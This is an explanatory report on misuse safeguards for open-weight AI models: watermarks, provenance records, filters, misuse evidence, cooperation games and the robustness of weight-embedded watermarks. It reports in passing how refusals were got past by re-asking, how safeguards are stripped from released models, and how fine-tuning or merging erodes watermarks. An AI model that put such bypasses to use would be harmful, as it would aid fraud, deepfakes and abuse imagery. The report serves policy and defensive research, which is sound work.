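# Shared Watermarks, Provenance Records and Safety Filters for Open-Source AI

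## What changes when a model's weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies, universities and non-profit groups publish such models for text, images, audio and video. In late 2026, the best open-weight language models trail the strongest commercial ones by a few months. People use open-weight models to build products, do research and keep private data on their own machines. Some also use them for fraud, sexual imagery of real people without their consent, and attacks on computer systems. Once a model is published, its developer has little power to stop this. Developers, distributors and governments are therefore interested in tools they could build and maintain together: watermarks, signed records of a file's origin, filters, and safeguards trained into the model itself.

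### Closed models, open weights and open source

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) treat the weights as the part of a model that matters most for governance. Producing them takes great resources, and anyone who holds them can reuse or change the model.

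The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send requests to those servers, often through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), so the developer can inspect or refuse a request, close a user's account or withdraw the model. Users of an open-weight model can run their own copy of the weights without going through the developer. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but it restricts users only as far as the developer can enforce it. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

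People often call models with public weights "open source", but most of them release too little to fit the term. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, published by the Open Source Initiative, reserves it for systems released under legal terms the Initiative approves, with the parameters, the code used to build the dataset and train the model, and whatever training data the developer may legally share. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations' open-source offices, lists OLMo and Pythia as examples that meet this definition and Llama, Mixtral and Granite as models that fall short. The distinction matters for scrutiny, because outsiders need the code and data to rebuild a model or check what its developer removed from the training set. It matters much less for misuse, which requires only the weights.

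### What a user can do with the weights

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and separate code picks one at random according to those probabilities. This step is called *sampling*, and whoever runs the model can rewrite the code that does it.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on new data, usually to adapt it to a task, at a small fraction of the original cost. *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models without further training, for instance by averaging them. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer digits, so the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware, with some loss of accuracy. Hobbyists and companies routinely do all three for harmless reasons. But all three alter the model, so anything a developer has hidden in the weights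 or trained into them has to survive these changes.

Two facts follow from the user's control of the copy, and the worth of every shared tool turns on them: **the user can switch off any safeguard that runs outside the weights, and the developer cannot recall a release.**

Providers of closed models rely heavily on safeguards outside the model. They run classifiers (smaller models that sort requests into harmless and harmful), monitor usage, and ban abusive accounts. All these measures require control over access, so nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A user who downloads the model runs it without these safeguards and needs no attack to get around them.

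Safeguards inside the weights are harder to remove, though often only slightly. The most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI says someone with the weights can often reverse it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, sometimes declined a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often missed the change.

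A developer can delete its download page, end support or change the licence for later versions, but existing copies still work and their owners can pass them on. The non-profit Partnership on AI acknowledges, in a framework discussed below, that after an open release the original developers effectively cannot decommission the systems that others build. When the provider of a closed model fixes a flaw, every user gets the fix at once, but an improved open-weight version reaches only those who choose to download it, and anyone who valued the flaw can keep the old file. Any protection a developer wants a model to have must therefore be in the weights when they are released.

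Neither fact applies fully to people who use an open-weight model on somebody else's servers. Large models need expensive hardware, and many users would rather pay a company to run one for them. That company can filter, mark and monitor much as the provider of a closed model does. How far this protects the public is uncertain, since people determined to misuse a model are the most likely to move to a private machine, and a given level of capability soon stops requiring expensive hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by a group that measures AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the most capable models from a year or less before.

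### What openness gives

The properties that prevent supervision are also valuable. AISI, which works on misuse risks, lists several benefits. An organisation can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to the developer. It can adapt the model to its own task and build on it knowing that no supplier will alter or retire it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires the weights because researchers need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

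Lower cost is another attraction of open-weight models, for attackers as well as legitimate users. One long run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, at advertised prices. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The benefit of not depending on a few suppliers has become more concrete in 2026. In June the US government ordered Anthropic under export controls to bar foreign nationals from its cyber-capable Mythos model (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). No government can issue such an order for a file already on a foreign user's disk.

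The size of the economic benefit is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models and reasoned from related cases, including an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. That estimate applies only by analogy, since a model that a developer trains once at great expense and then publishes differs a good deal from software that thousands of volunteers improve together.

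### Watermarks, provenance records and safety filters

Three families of tools recur in proposals for reducing misuse, and each deals with a different question.

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated text, images, audio or video that lets a matching detector identify the content as model-made. In text, for example, the sampling code can slightly favour certain tokens in a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can measure. Users of an open-weight model control that code, so they can turn the watermark off. The alternative is a weight-embedded watermark, which the developer builds into the model's parameters so that ordinary use produces marked output.

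A provenance record is cryptographically signed data attached to a file that describes how, when and with what tool someone made or edited it. The signature lets a checker detect tampering with the record, but it doesn't stop anyone from removing the record or using a tool that never writes one. A missing record or watermark therefore proves little.

A safety filter is a separate program that checks training data, prompts or outputs and blocks or flags harmful material. One simple form, hash matching, compares a file's short digital fingerprint with a shared list of fingerprints of known harmful files. Anyone who downloads a model can delete a filter on its prompts or outputs, because that filter runs outside the model. A filter on training data is applied before release, so users cannot undo it by deleting code, though fine-tuning on the excluded material may put some of it back.

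### From model provider to content platform

How useful each of these tools is depends on who uses it. In April 2024, Partnership on AI and GitHub, the code-sharing site, held a workshop on this question. The resulting framework, Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, divides 15 measures among four kinds of actor, with content platforms further downstream. Its running example, sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, illustrates this division well.

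The *model provider* trains the model and publishes the weights. It has the widest choice of tools. It can screen the training data, embed a watermark, train in safeguards and publish a filter for others to use, as Meta did with Llama Guard. It can also release the model in stages, first to a few partners and later to everyone. In August 2026, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 first to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, Epoch AI was ranking it as an open-weight model. A staged release gives the provider time to find problems before the weights are public.

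The *model adapter* fine-tunes a published model or merges it with others, and often publishes the result. Conscientious adapters can screen their own data, preserve the provider's safeguards and add a filter, but the provider can't make them do so. An adapter who wants a model for making abusive images will skip the screening and the filter and remove the safeguards.

A *model host* is a site or service where people download or run models. Hugging Face, the largest repository, held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. A host that runs models for its customers can apply every tool in the list. A host that only offers downloads can review documentation, remove models built for abuse or make them harder to find, and suspend the accounts behind them. Partnership on AI notes that enforcement is weaker against people who download models than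 against those who upload them, because it works through log-ins.

The *application developer* puts a model inside a product. It can filter prompts and outputs, attach provenance records, add visible labels to AI content and accept user reports. The *content platform*, such as a social network, receives only the finished file. It can look for watermarks, read provenance records, match hashes and slow the spread of what it finds.

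Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home bypasses the adapter, the host's servers and the application developer. That leaves only the provider, before release, and the platform, after publication, to apply safeguards, and a fraudulent message sent privately may never pass through a platform that checks for anything. Even when all of these parties are involved, each can assume that another is applying the safeguards, and Partnership on AI cites studies in which nobody took responsibility for this reason. The framework is also out of date on one point. In 2024 it described embedding a watermark in a language model's weights as infeasible, but researchers have since done it, with limits that a later section covers.

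### How far open models trail closed ones

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, leads with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November 2026. Z.ai and DeepSeek have also produced leading models this year. The best American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo.

Open-weight models' distance from the frontier is usually expressed in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, matched each open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index that puts models of different dates on one scale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo was 177 days behind, which puts the leading Chinese and American open models about three months apart. The real distance from the frontier could be greater, because Raschka counted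 only public releases and laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

Other measurements are broadly similar, though the gap is wider in some fields. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its general index. It put the gap in hacking ability in October at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's July estimate for hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two ends of AISI's range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

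Figures like these may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen, even unintentionally. AISI, however, thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

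AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) gives the newest result. It found that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while open models had become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. On one network, Martin reports, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the result does not show that Kimi could break into a well-guarded company.

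AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before everyone has the same ability without the same safeguards. Those who build shared tools also have limited time, because a watermark or trained-in safeguard has to be ready before the next strong model comes out, and the model's developer has to choose to include it. At present, the developers whose choice matters most are Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and much of the harm from a misused model would affect people in other countries.

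## Why misuse crosses borders and when cooperation pays

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an *externality*. The usual example is factory smoke, which harms neighbours who neither own the factory nor buy from it. A *misuse externality* is harm from misuse that falls on people other than the developer who released the model and the user who gained from misusing it. A fraudster in one country can download a model from a developer in a second country and use it to rob someone in a third. The developer doesn't pay for the loss, so it has too little reason to spend money preventing it.

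A developer that gives its weights away also captures only a small part of their benefit to researchers and businesses elsewhere. Externalities alone therefore don't show whether releasing a model does more good than harm, but they are a reason to adopt safeguards that reduce the harm and keep most of the benefit. The strength of that reason depends on how much harm open models cause, which researchers have measured in only a few areas.

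### Deepfake models on public sites

The clearest evidence concerns deepfakes, realistic fake images of identifiable people. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt studied the models that produce them. Most of these are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that store the results of fine-tuning without changing the original weights. Making a LoRA of a person takes a few dozen photographs and a good home computer.

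The Oxford researchers first collected every model variant tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 variants, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers took a closer look at 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They labelled each variant by hand, based on its name and description. Just over 2,000 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those targeted women.

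Finally, the researchers compared the two sites' rules. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it. Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people but had no explicit rule against a model of someone who hadn't agreed to it. About 90% of the deepfake variants in the hand-labelled sample were on Civitai. The comparison is uneven because the researchers looked only at LoRAs on Civitai, the format deepfake makers prefer. But the difference is large, with 18% of the Civitai variants targeting real people, compared with 4% on Hugging Face.

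This misuse crosses borders. Flux comes from a German company, Civitai is American, and the most popular targets include Hollywood and Chinese film stars.

Hawkins and colleagues counted files and downloads but generated no images themselves, so the number of victims is unknown. Some downloads probably led to nothing worse than a fake portrait. About 15% of the "Celebrity" variants also carried the tag "sexy", but that may understate how many had a sexual purpose, because Civitai's rules gave makers a reason to hide it. The count also omits anything people share privately. It is still valuable because it ties the problem to open models, whose original weights people need to make and run a LoRA.

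### AI-made abuse imagery

Figures on child sexual abuse imagery are more recent but harder to tie to open models. They come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material worldwide and works to have it removed. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity's analysts confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025.

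Those figures cover still images, but video has grown far faster. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Yet the combined total of images and videos rose only 14% in 2025, to 8,029, according to the Foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). If the Foundation counted the same way in both years, the number of stills fell by about a third in 2025, from about 7,000 in 2024, before rising again.

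AI-made material remains a small part of reported abuse imagery. The Foundation confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Only 491 reports contained realistic AI-made material, up from 193 a year earlier, according to the Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

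None of these counts separates open models from closed ones, so the evidence on which kind offenders use comes from analysts who observe their forums. The analysts report that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" because they run offline and nobody moderates them. One dark-web forum offered 202 custom models in December 2025, some of them trained to reproduce the likeness of known victims. Members of some forums warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because a company could trace users. This is good evidence that determined offenders prefer open models, but it doesn't show what share of the images those models produced. The Foundation also found abuse images on chatbot services and describes apps that "undress" people in photographs, but the totals don't show which models these use.

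Children in Britain made 420 reports of faked sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. These counts include images faked with ordinary photo editing as well as AI, so they are weak evidence about open models.

National laws reach only part of this activity. Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to produce abuse imagery, as bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports. In March 2026, the Foundation found that no US federal law explicitly banned such models. An offender can use a model from a forum hosted wherever the law is weakest.

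### Three ways separate efforts add up

A safeguard that protects people everywhere is a *public good*. Nobody can shut others out of its protection, and one person's protection leaves no less for anyone else. Everyone therefore has a reason to *free-ride*, that is, to let others pay. How serious this problem is depends on how separate efforts combine, and Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways:

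- **Sum:** the total effort counts. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an example, since every tonne helps.
- **Weakest link:** the smallest effort counts. A disease survives if one country fails to eradicate it.
- **Best shot:** the largest effort counts. If one country can deflect an asteroid, a second, weaker attempt adds nothing.

Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, a 2007 book on global public goods, applies the same three types to relations between states.

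Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer security and made the incentives exact. With two parties, each chooses its own effort x to maximise

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · v − c · x

Here P is the probability that the system holds, v is what that is worth to the party, and c is the cost of each unit of effort. F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts. When efforts add up, a party working alone stops where v · P′ = c, because one more unit of effort would cost the party as much as it would gain. If costs are equal, the best level of effort for the two together is higher, where (v₁ + v₂) · P′ = c, because the party doing the work ignores the benefit to the other, which is the externality.

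In Varian's model, the party with the most to gain relative to its cost does all the work under both sum and best shot, and the other free-rides. Under weakest link, effort beyond the other party's is wasted, so each matches the other up to its own limit. Many levels of effort are then stable, from none up to a maximum that depends on the party with the least to gain relative to its cost. If parties' costs differ, adding more parties tends to make a system more reliable under sum and less reliable under weakest link.

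Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply is mildest under weakest link and most severe under best shot, where everyone can wait for somebody else to act. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play all three games, taking turns, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

Building a safety filter is close to best shot. One good free filter can serve every host and application, and ten mediocre ones add little. The danger is that each company waits for another to build it, though a single large company or government may gain enough to pay for it alone. (A later section covers how filters are built and funded.)

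Watermark coverage is harder to classify because it depends on the user. For casual users, who take whichever model is convenient, coverage is a sum, because each additional developer that embeds a watermark adds to the share of AI content that detectors can recognise. Determined users look for a model without a watermark and need only one, which makes coverage close to a weakest-link problem. But a poor model is little use to someone who wants a convincing fake, so the weakest link is the most capable model without a watermark.

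### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Five developers publish open-weight models of equal ability. Each bears 8% of the harm that misuse causes worldwide, for instance through lawsuits or fraud against its own customers. The remaining 60% falls on people who have no say in whether developers adopt safeguards. A safeguard costs a developer 11 units to adopt and prevents 100 units of harm from that developer's model.

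Suppose first that misusers never switch models. A developer that adopts spends 11 and gets back 8, its share of the harm prevented. It loses 3 whatever the others do, so each developer abstains. Yet if all five adopted, they would prevent 500 units of harm. Each would avoid 40 and spend 11, leaving it 29 better off. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would do better if everyone cooperated.

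Now suppose that 90% of a protected model's misusers switch whenever an equally good unprotected model is available. A lone adopter prevents only 10 units of harm, of which its share is 0.8. If all five developers adopt, misusers have no unprotected model to switch to, and each developer is again 29 better off. A developer that then drops out saves 11, but the other four safeguards now prevent only 10 units each, and its share of those 40 units is 3.2. It would be left with 3.2 instead of 29, so no developer wants to drop out. But if none has adopted, none wants to go first, because it would give up 11 to gain 0.8. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, in which each player does best to cooperate if it expects the others to, and to abstain otherwise.

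| A developer's gain or loss | None of the other four adopts | All of the other four adopt |
|---|---|---|
| No switching: adopt | −3 | 29 |
| No switching: abstain | 0 | 32 |
| 90% switch: adopt | −10.2 | 29 |
| 90% switch: abstain | 0 | 3.2 |

When misusers switch to unprotected models, acting alone becomes almost useless, but a universal agreement becomes easier to keep because a developer that drops out attracts misusers from all four of the others. With these numbers, universal adoption becomes stable once just over 9% of misusers switch, far below 90%.

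The forum members who avoid traceable services show that some offenders choose models this way. The concentration of deepfake variants on Civitai fits this pattern, though it doesn't prove that anyone moved there from a stricter site. Nobody has measured what share of all misusers switch.

Even if every developer joins the agreement, one may leave for profit. The only supplier of an unprotected model may win customers, including lawful ones who dislike restrictions. A developer will leave if being that supplier earns it more than 25.8, the difference between 29 and 3.2.

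A developer may also drop out because it bears too little of the harm. In the second game, dropping out raises global harm by 460 units and saves the developer 11. A developer that bears less than about 2.4% of global harm would suffer less than 11 units of the increase, so it leaves even without extra profit. The 8% share in the example may be too high for a company whose victims live mostly abroad. Governments bear more of the harm than companies do, which gives them a reason to make developers take it into account.

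### Cutting costs and building trust

Sharing the cost of tools helps in both games. Suppose 6 of the 11 units go to building the safeguard and 5 to fitting it to a model. If the five developers build it together, each pays 1.2 units for building and 5 for fitting, a total of 6.2. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is less than the 8 units each gets back, so every developer now adopts out of self-interest. If somebody else gives the tool away, each developer pays only the 5 units for fitting.

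In the assurance game, a lone adopter still loses at these costs, but adopting becomes a better gamble. At a cost of 11, a developer should adopt if it sees at least a 28% chance that all four others will. At a cost of 6.2, a 15% chance is enough. Because all four must adopt, the required likelihood for each one is higher. If they decide independently, each must be about 73% likely to adopt at the higher cost and 62% at the lower.

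Assurance that other developers will adopt matters only when misusers switch. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that is certain the others will adopt still gains by abstaining, though a penalty of more than 3 units for each abstainer would change that. In the assurance game, developers mainly need reliable evidence of what the others are doing. The difference matters for diplomacy. In Barrett's view, as summarised in Ruhr University Bochum's lecture slides *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), states struggle to enforce voluntary agreements but find it relatively easy to coordinate.

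Varian's paper offers two ways to secure the better outcome. The first is for the parties to act in turn and in public. When each party in a weakest-link game can see what the earlier ones did, only the best of the stable outcomes remains. In the example, the fifth developer will adopt if the first four have. The fourth knows this and adopts too, and so on back to the first, which can safely start. This works only if each developer knows that the later ones would not profit much by abstaining, and if outsiders can check that a safeguard is really there. The second is a legal standard of due care, which makes a party liable only if it falls short of a stated level and gives everyone a common level to aim for.

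The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also used penalties. Once enough countries had signed, it imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply. Anomaly's review of *Why Cooperate?* (2009) describes Barrett's argument that these sanctions made free-riding expensive and assured each country that the others would take part. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only 38 wealthy countries and did neither. Anomaly adds that substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals were cheap, while alternatives to fossil fuels were not. Sanctions are easier to agree on when compliance costs little, which is another reason to share the cost of tools.

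An old unprotected release limits what developers can achieve in both games. In the game without switching, new safeguards don't affect people who keep using the old model. If half of a developer's misusers stay with last year's version, a safeguard on the new one prevents 50 units of harm and returns 4 to the developer instead of 8. In the game with switching, misusers can move to the old model even after all five developers adopt safeguards. If the old model is as good as the new ones for every purpose, universal adoption prevents only 50 of the 500 units, and each developer pays 11 to get back 4. If it is as good only for some purposes, the agreement can survive, and with these numbers it holds until the old model can serve about 72% of misuse, measured by the harm done.

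### Whether existing models leave little to prevent

Some people argue that safeguards on new open models are hardly worth having, because one more model changes little if existing models already make a harm possible.

OpenAI applied similar reasoning when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* how the company delayed the release and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. It released gpt-oss after concluding that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Users have since made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its safeguards removed.

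Comparing a new model with existing ones is sensible for a single release, but each release changes the standard for the next. If every new model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the last, ten releases can raise the danger by 63%, even though no developer has taken a large step. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to open. The least careful developer can therefore loosen the standard for everyone. Including closed models in the comparison weakens the test further, because their providers can still supervise users.

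The deepfake study partly tests the objection. Stable Diffusion had been available since 2022, and people were already using it to depict real women. If existing models had been enough, a new one should have made little difference. But uploads of "Celebrity" variants jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. In the hand-labelled sample, 29% of Flux variants targeted real people, compared with 7% of Stable Diffusion variants. The timing doesn't show how much of the jump came from Flux's quality, Civitai's growth or cheaper fine-tuning. Some makers may simply have remade old variants on a better model, but demand had clearly not been met.

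The surge in AI-generated abuse videos in 2025 is stronger evidence that new capabilities lead to new harms. Offenders had been able to generate still images for years, but realistic video was new. The Foundation's count doesn't show how many of the videos came from open models, so it supports this general point better than it supports any claim about a particular release.

The objection is most convincing where old tools stay useful. A safeguard on the next image model won't affect offenders whose current model meets their needs. In hacking, however, defenders fix the flaws that last year's models could find, so attackers need newer models to find new ones. A safeguard on a new model can therefore still prevent harm, provided no rival has released an equally capable model without a safeguard.

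## Text watermarks built into model weights

A text watermark lets other people recognise what a model wrote, so a platform can trace a thousand fake reviews to one model, or an investigator can connect messages from many accounts. It doesn't prevent misuse, and it doesn't identify the user, because every copy of the model leaves the same mark.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme designed for closed models, and much of the work on text builds on it. The difficulty since then has been making a similar scheme work when the user controls the model.

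### The red-green watermark

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, known as a *logit*. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the token. The watermark changes the logits slightly before the sampling code picks a token. For each new token, the code does the following:

1. A hash function (a formula that scrambles its input in a repeatable way) turns the previous token and a secret key into a number.
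2. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a *green list*, containing a fraction γ of all tokens, and a *red list* with the rest.
3. The code adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token.
4. It converts the logits into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

The lists change with every token, so readers see no pattern. Someone with the key can rebuild each list from the text, without the model or the prompt.

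Adding δ to a green token's logit multiplies its odds against the red tokens by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If the green tokens together had a 25% chance of being chosen before, they now have a 71% chance. But if the model gives "Obama" a 99% probability after "Barack", and "Obama" is red, the model will still write "Obama" at least 93% of the time. The watermark therefore has the most effect where several words would do equally well. This protects the quality of the text, but it leaves computer code and familiar quotations only weakly marked.

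To test a text, the detector counts its green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will hit a green token about γ of the time, by chance. If the text has T tokens and g of them are green, the test score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation expected by chance. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, about 50 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text with 90 green tokens has z ≈ 6.5, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion texts. A text with 58 has z ≈ 1.3. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is z = 2.33, or at least 65 green tokens, so the detector would not flag the second text.

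Detection depends on the text's length as well as the watermark's strength, because z grows with the square root of T. Reaching the threshold takes about 26 tokens if 45% are green, as in the first text, and about 640 if 29% are green, as in the second. A faded mark can therefore still help a platform that pools many posts from one account, but not one that checks a single short message.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on 200-token texts from a small open model, with half the vocabulary green. They set the threshold at z = 4, which wrongly flags about three human texts in 100,000, and still caught 98.4% of the marked texts. Light editing doesn't remove a strong mark. If a 1,000-token text is entirely green, an editor who knows the lists can spoil at most 400 tokens by changing 200, because each change can spoil both the new token and the one after it, whose list depends on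 it. That leaves 600 green tokens and a z of about 6.3, still above the threshold.

All this happens in the sampling code. The provider of a closed model runs that code itself, and some providers now use it to mark text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, another sampling-time watermark. But the user of an open-weight model can delete step 3, which doesn't make the text worse and may improve it.

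The developer therefore has to change the weights so that the model's ordinary probabilities favour the green tokens. Researchers have found several ways to do this.

### Teaching the mark to the model

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Gu and colleagues adapted it to watermarks in 2024. Their teacher is the original model with the green bias added by the sampling code, and the student starts as a copy of the original without the bias. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, write the quantity that training reduces as

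L(θ) = E_x Σ_t KL( f(p₀(· | x_<t), k) ‖ p_θ(· | x_<t) )

Here x is a training text and x_<t is the part of it before position t. The original model's probabilities for the next token are p₀, and f adds the green bias to them using the key k. The student's probabilities are p_θ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when they match. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to minimize this divergence, summed over positions and averaged over texts. The developer then publishes the student and keeps the original private. The detector counts green tokens as before.

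Distillation takes much less compute than training the original model. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) watermarked an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in about four hours on four GPUs.

The student has to learn a rule that looks random, and it learns only part of it. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, measured detection on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. A mark applied by sampling code scored 0.99, and the student's imitation of it scored 0.84. When the green list depended on the previous two tokens instead of one, the student scored only 0.54, even with a stronger bias. This is a limitation because rules that depend on more tokens are harder for an attacker to work out. In their own method, OpenMark, a small network selects which tokens to favour. The developer trains this network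 together with the student, so that the rule adapts to the student, and later uses it as the detector.

### Adding noise to the weights

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds a watermark without any training. Its key is a list of small random numbers, ξ, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The method adds each number to a different weight in part of the model (a single layer in the experiments). Language models tolerate small random changes well, so text quality hardly drops.

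The test for a text y is

ψ = ⟨ξ, ∇ log p(y)⟩ / (σ ‖∇ log p(y)‖)

The gradient, ∇ log p(y), is the direction in which moving the original weights would make the text more probable. The formula measures how closely that direction aligns with the noise. The two tend to align for text from the marked model, because the noise made such texts slightly more likely. For any other text they align only by chance, and ψ follows a standard normal distribution.

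This gives the test an unusually firm guarantee about false positives. A threshold of 2.33 will flag unmarked text 1% of the time, whoever or whatever wrote it, provided the writer had no access to the key. The detector is slow, however, because it has to run the text through the model and then calculate a gradient, whereas a red-green detector only counts tokens.

### Changing the output layer

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, August 2026) describes a third approach, which changes only the model's last layer. That layer is a matrix U, a large table of weights. It multiplies the model's internal state h, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, to produce the logits Uh. OpenStamp replaces U with U + ΔW, so the logits become Uh + ΔWh. The second term is the green bias, now part of the weights.

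The added matrix is a product of three others, ΔW = GSP, which act on the internal state from right to left:

- **P** rearranges the state so that passages with similar meanings end up close together.
- **S** selects from 254 fixed green lists according to where the state falls. Near a boundary it blends several lists.
- **G** contains the lists and adds δ to the logit of each token on the selected one.

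The green list therefore depends on the meaning of the preceding text instead of its last token. Rewording a passage usually preserves its meaning, so the reworded text tends to produce the same green lists.

To check a text, the developer compares its probability under the marked model with its probability under the original:

LLR = (1/T) Σ_t log [ p_marked(x_t | x_<t) / p_original(x_t | x_<t) ]

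A high score means that the marked model was more likely to write the text than the original model was. This *log-likelihood ratio* uses more information than a count of green tokens. At a 1% false positive rate, the ratio caught all of the same OpenStamp texts, while the count caught 86%.

OpenStamp's weakness is that its scores have no fixed scale. The score of an unmarked text varies with who or what wrote it, so no formula gives the probability of a false alarm, and the developer has to choose a threshold by testing the detector on sample texts. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of news articles might wrongly flag a higher or lower share of legal contracts or school essays. For accusations against individuals, GaussMark's guarantee about false alarms matters more than OpenStamp's higher detection rate.

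### What quantization, merging and fine-tuning do to a mark

People rarely use an open-weight model as its developer published it, so a watermark in the weights has to survive modification. Gloaguen and colleagues made the first systematic test of this in February 2025. They embedded several watermarks in Llama-2-7B and modified each marked model in ways that are common among users. Each modified model then wrote a 200-token continuation of each of 100 news articles. The detectors' thresholds allowed 5% false positives, so they would still flag about 5% of the texts if a watermark had vanished completely.

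| Change to the marked model | Distilled red-green mark detected | GaussMark detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits (NF4 method) | 98% | 97% |
| Pruning half the weights (WANDA method) | 100% | 97% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
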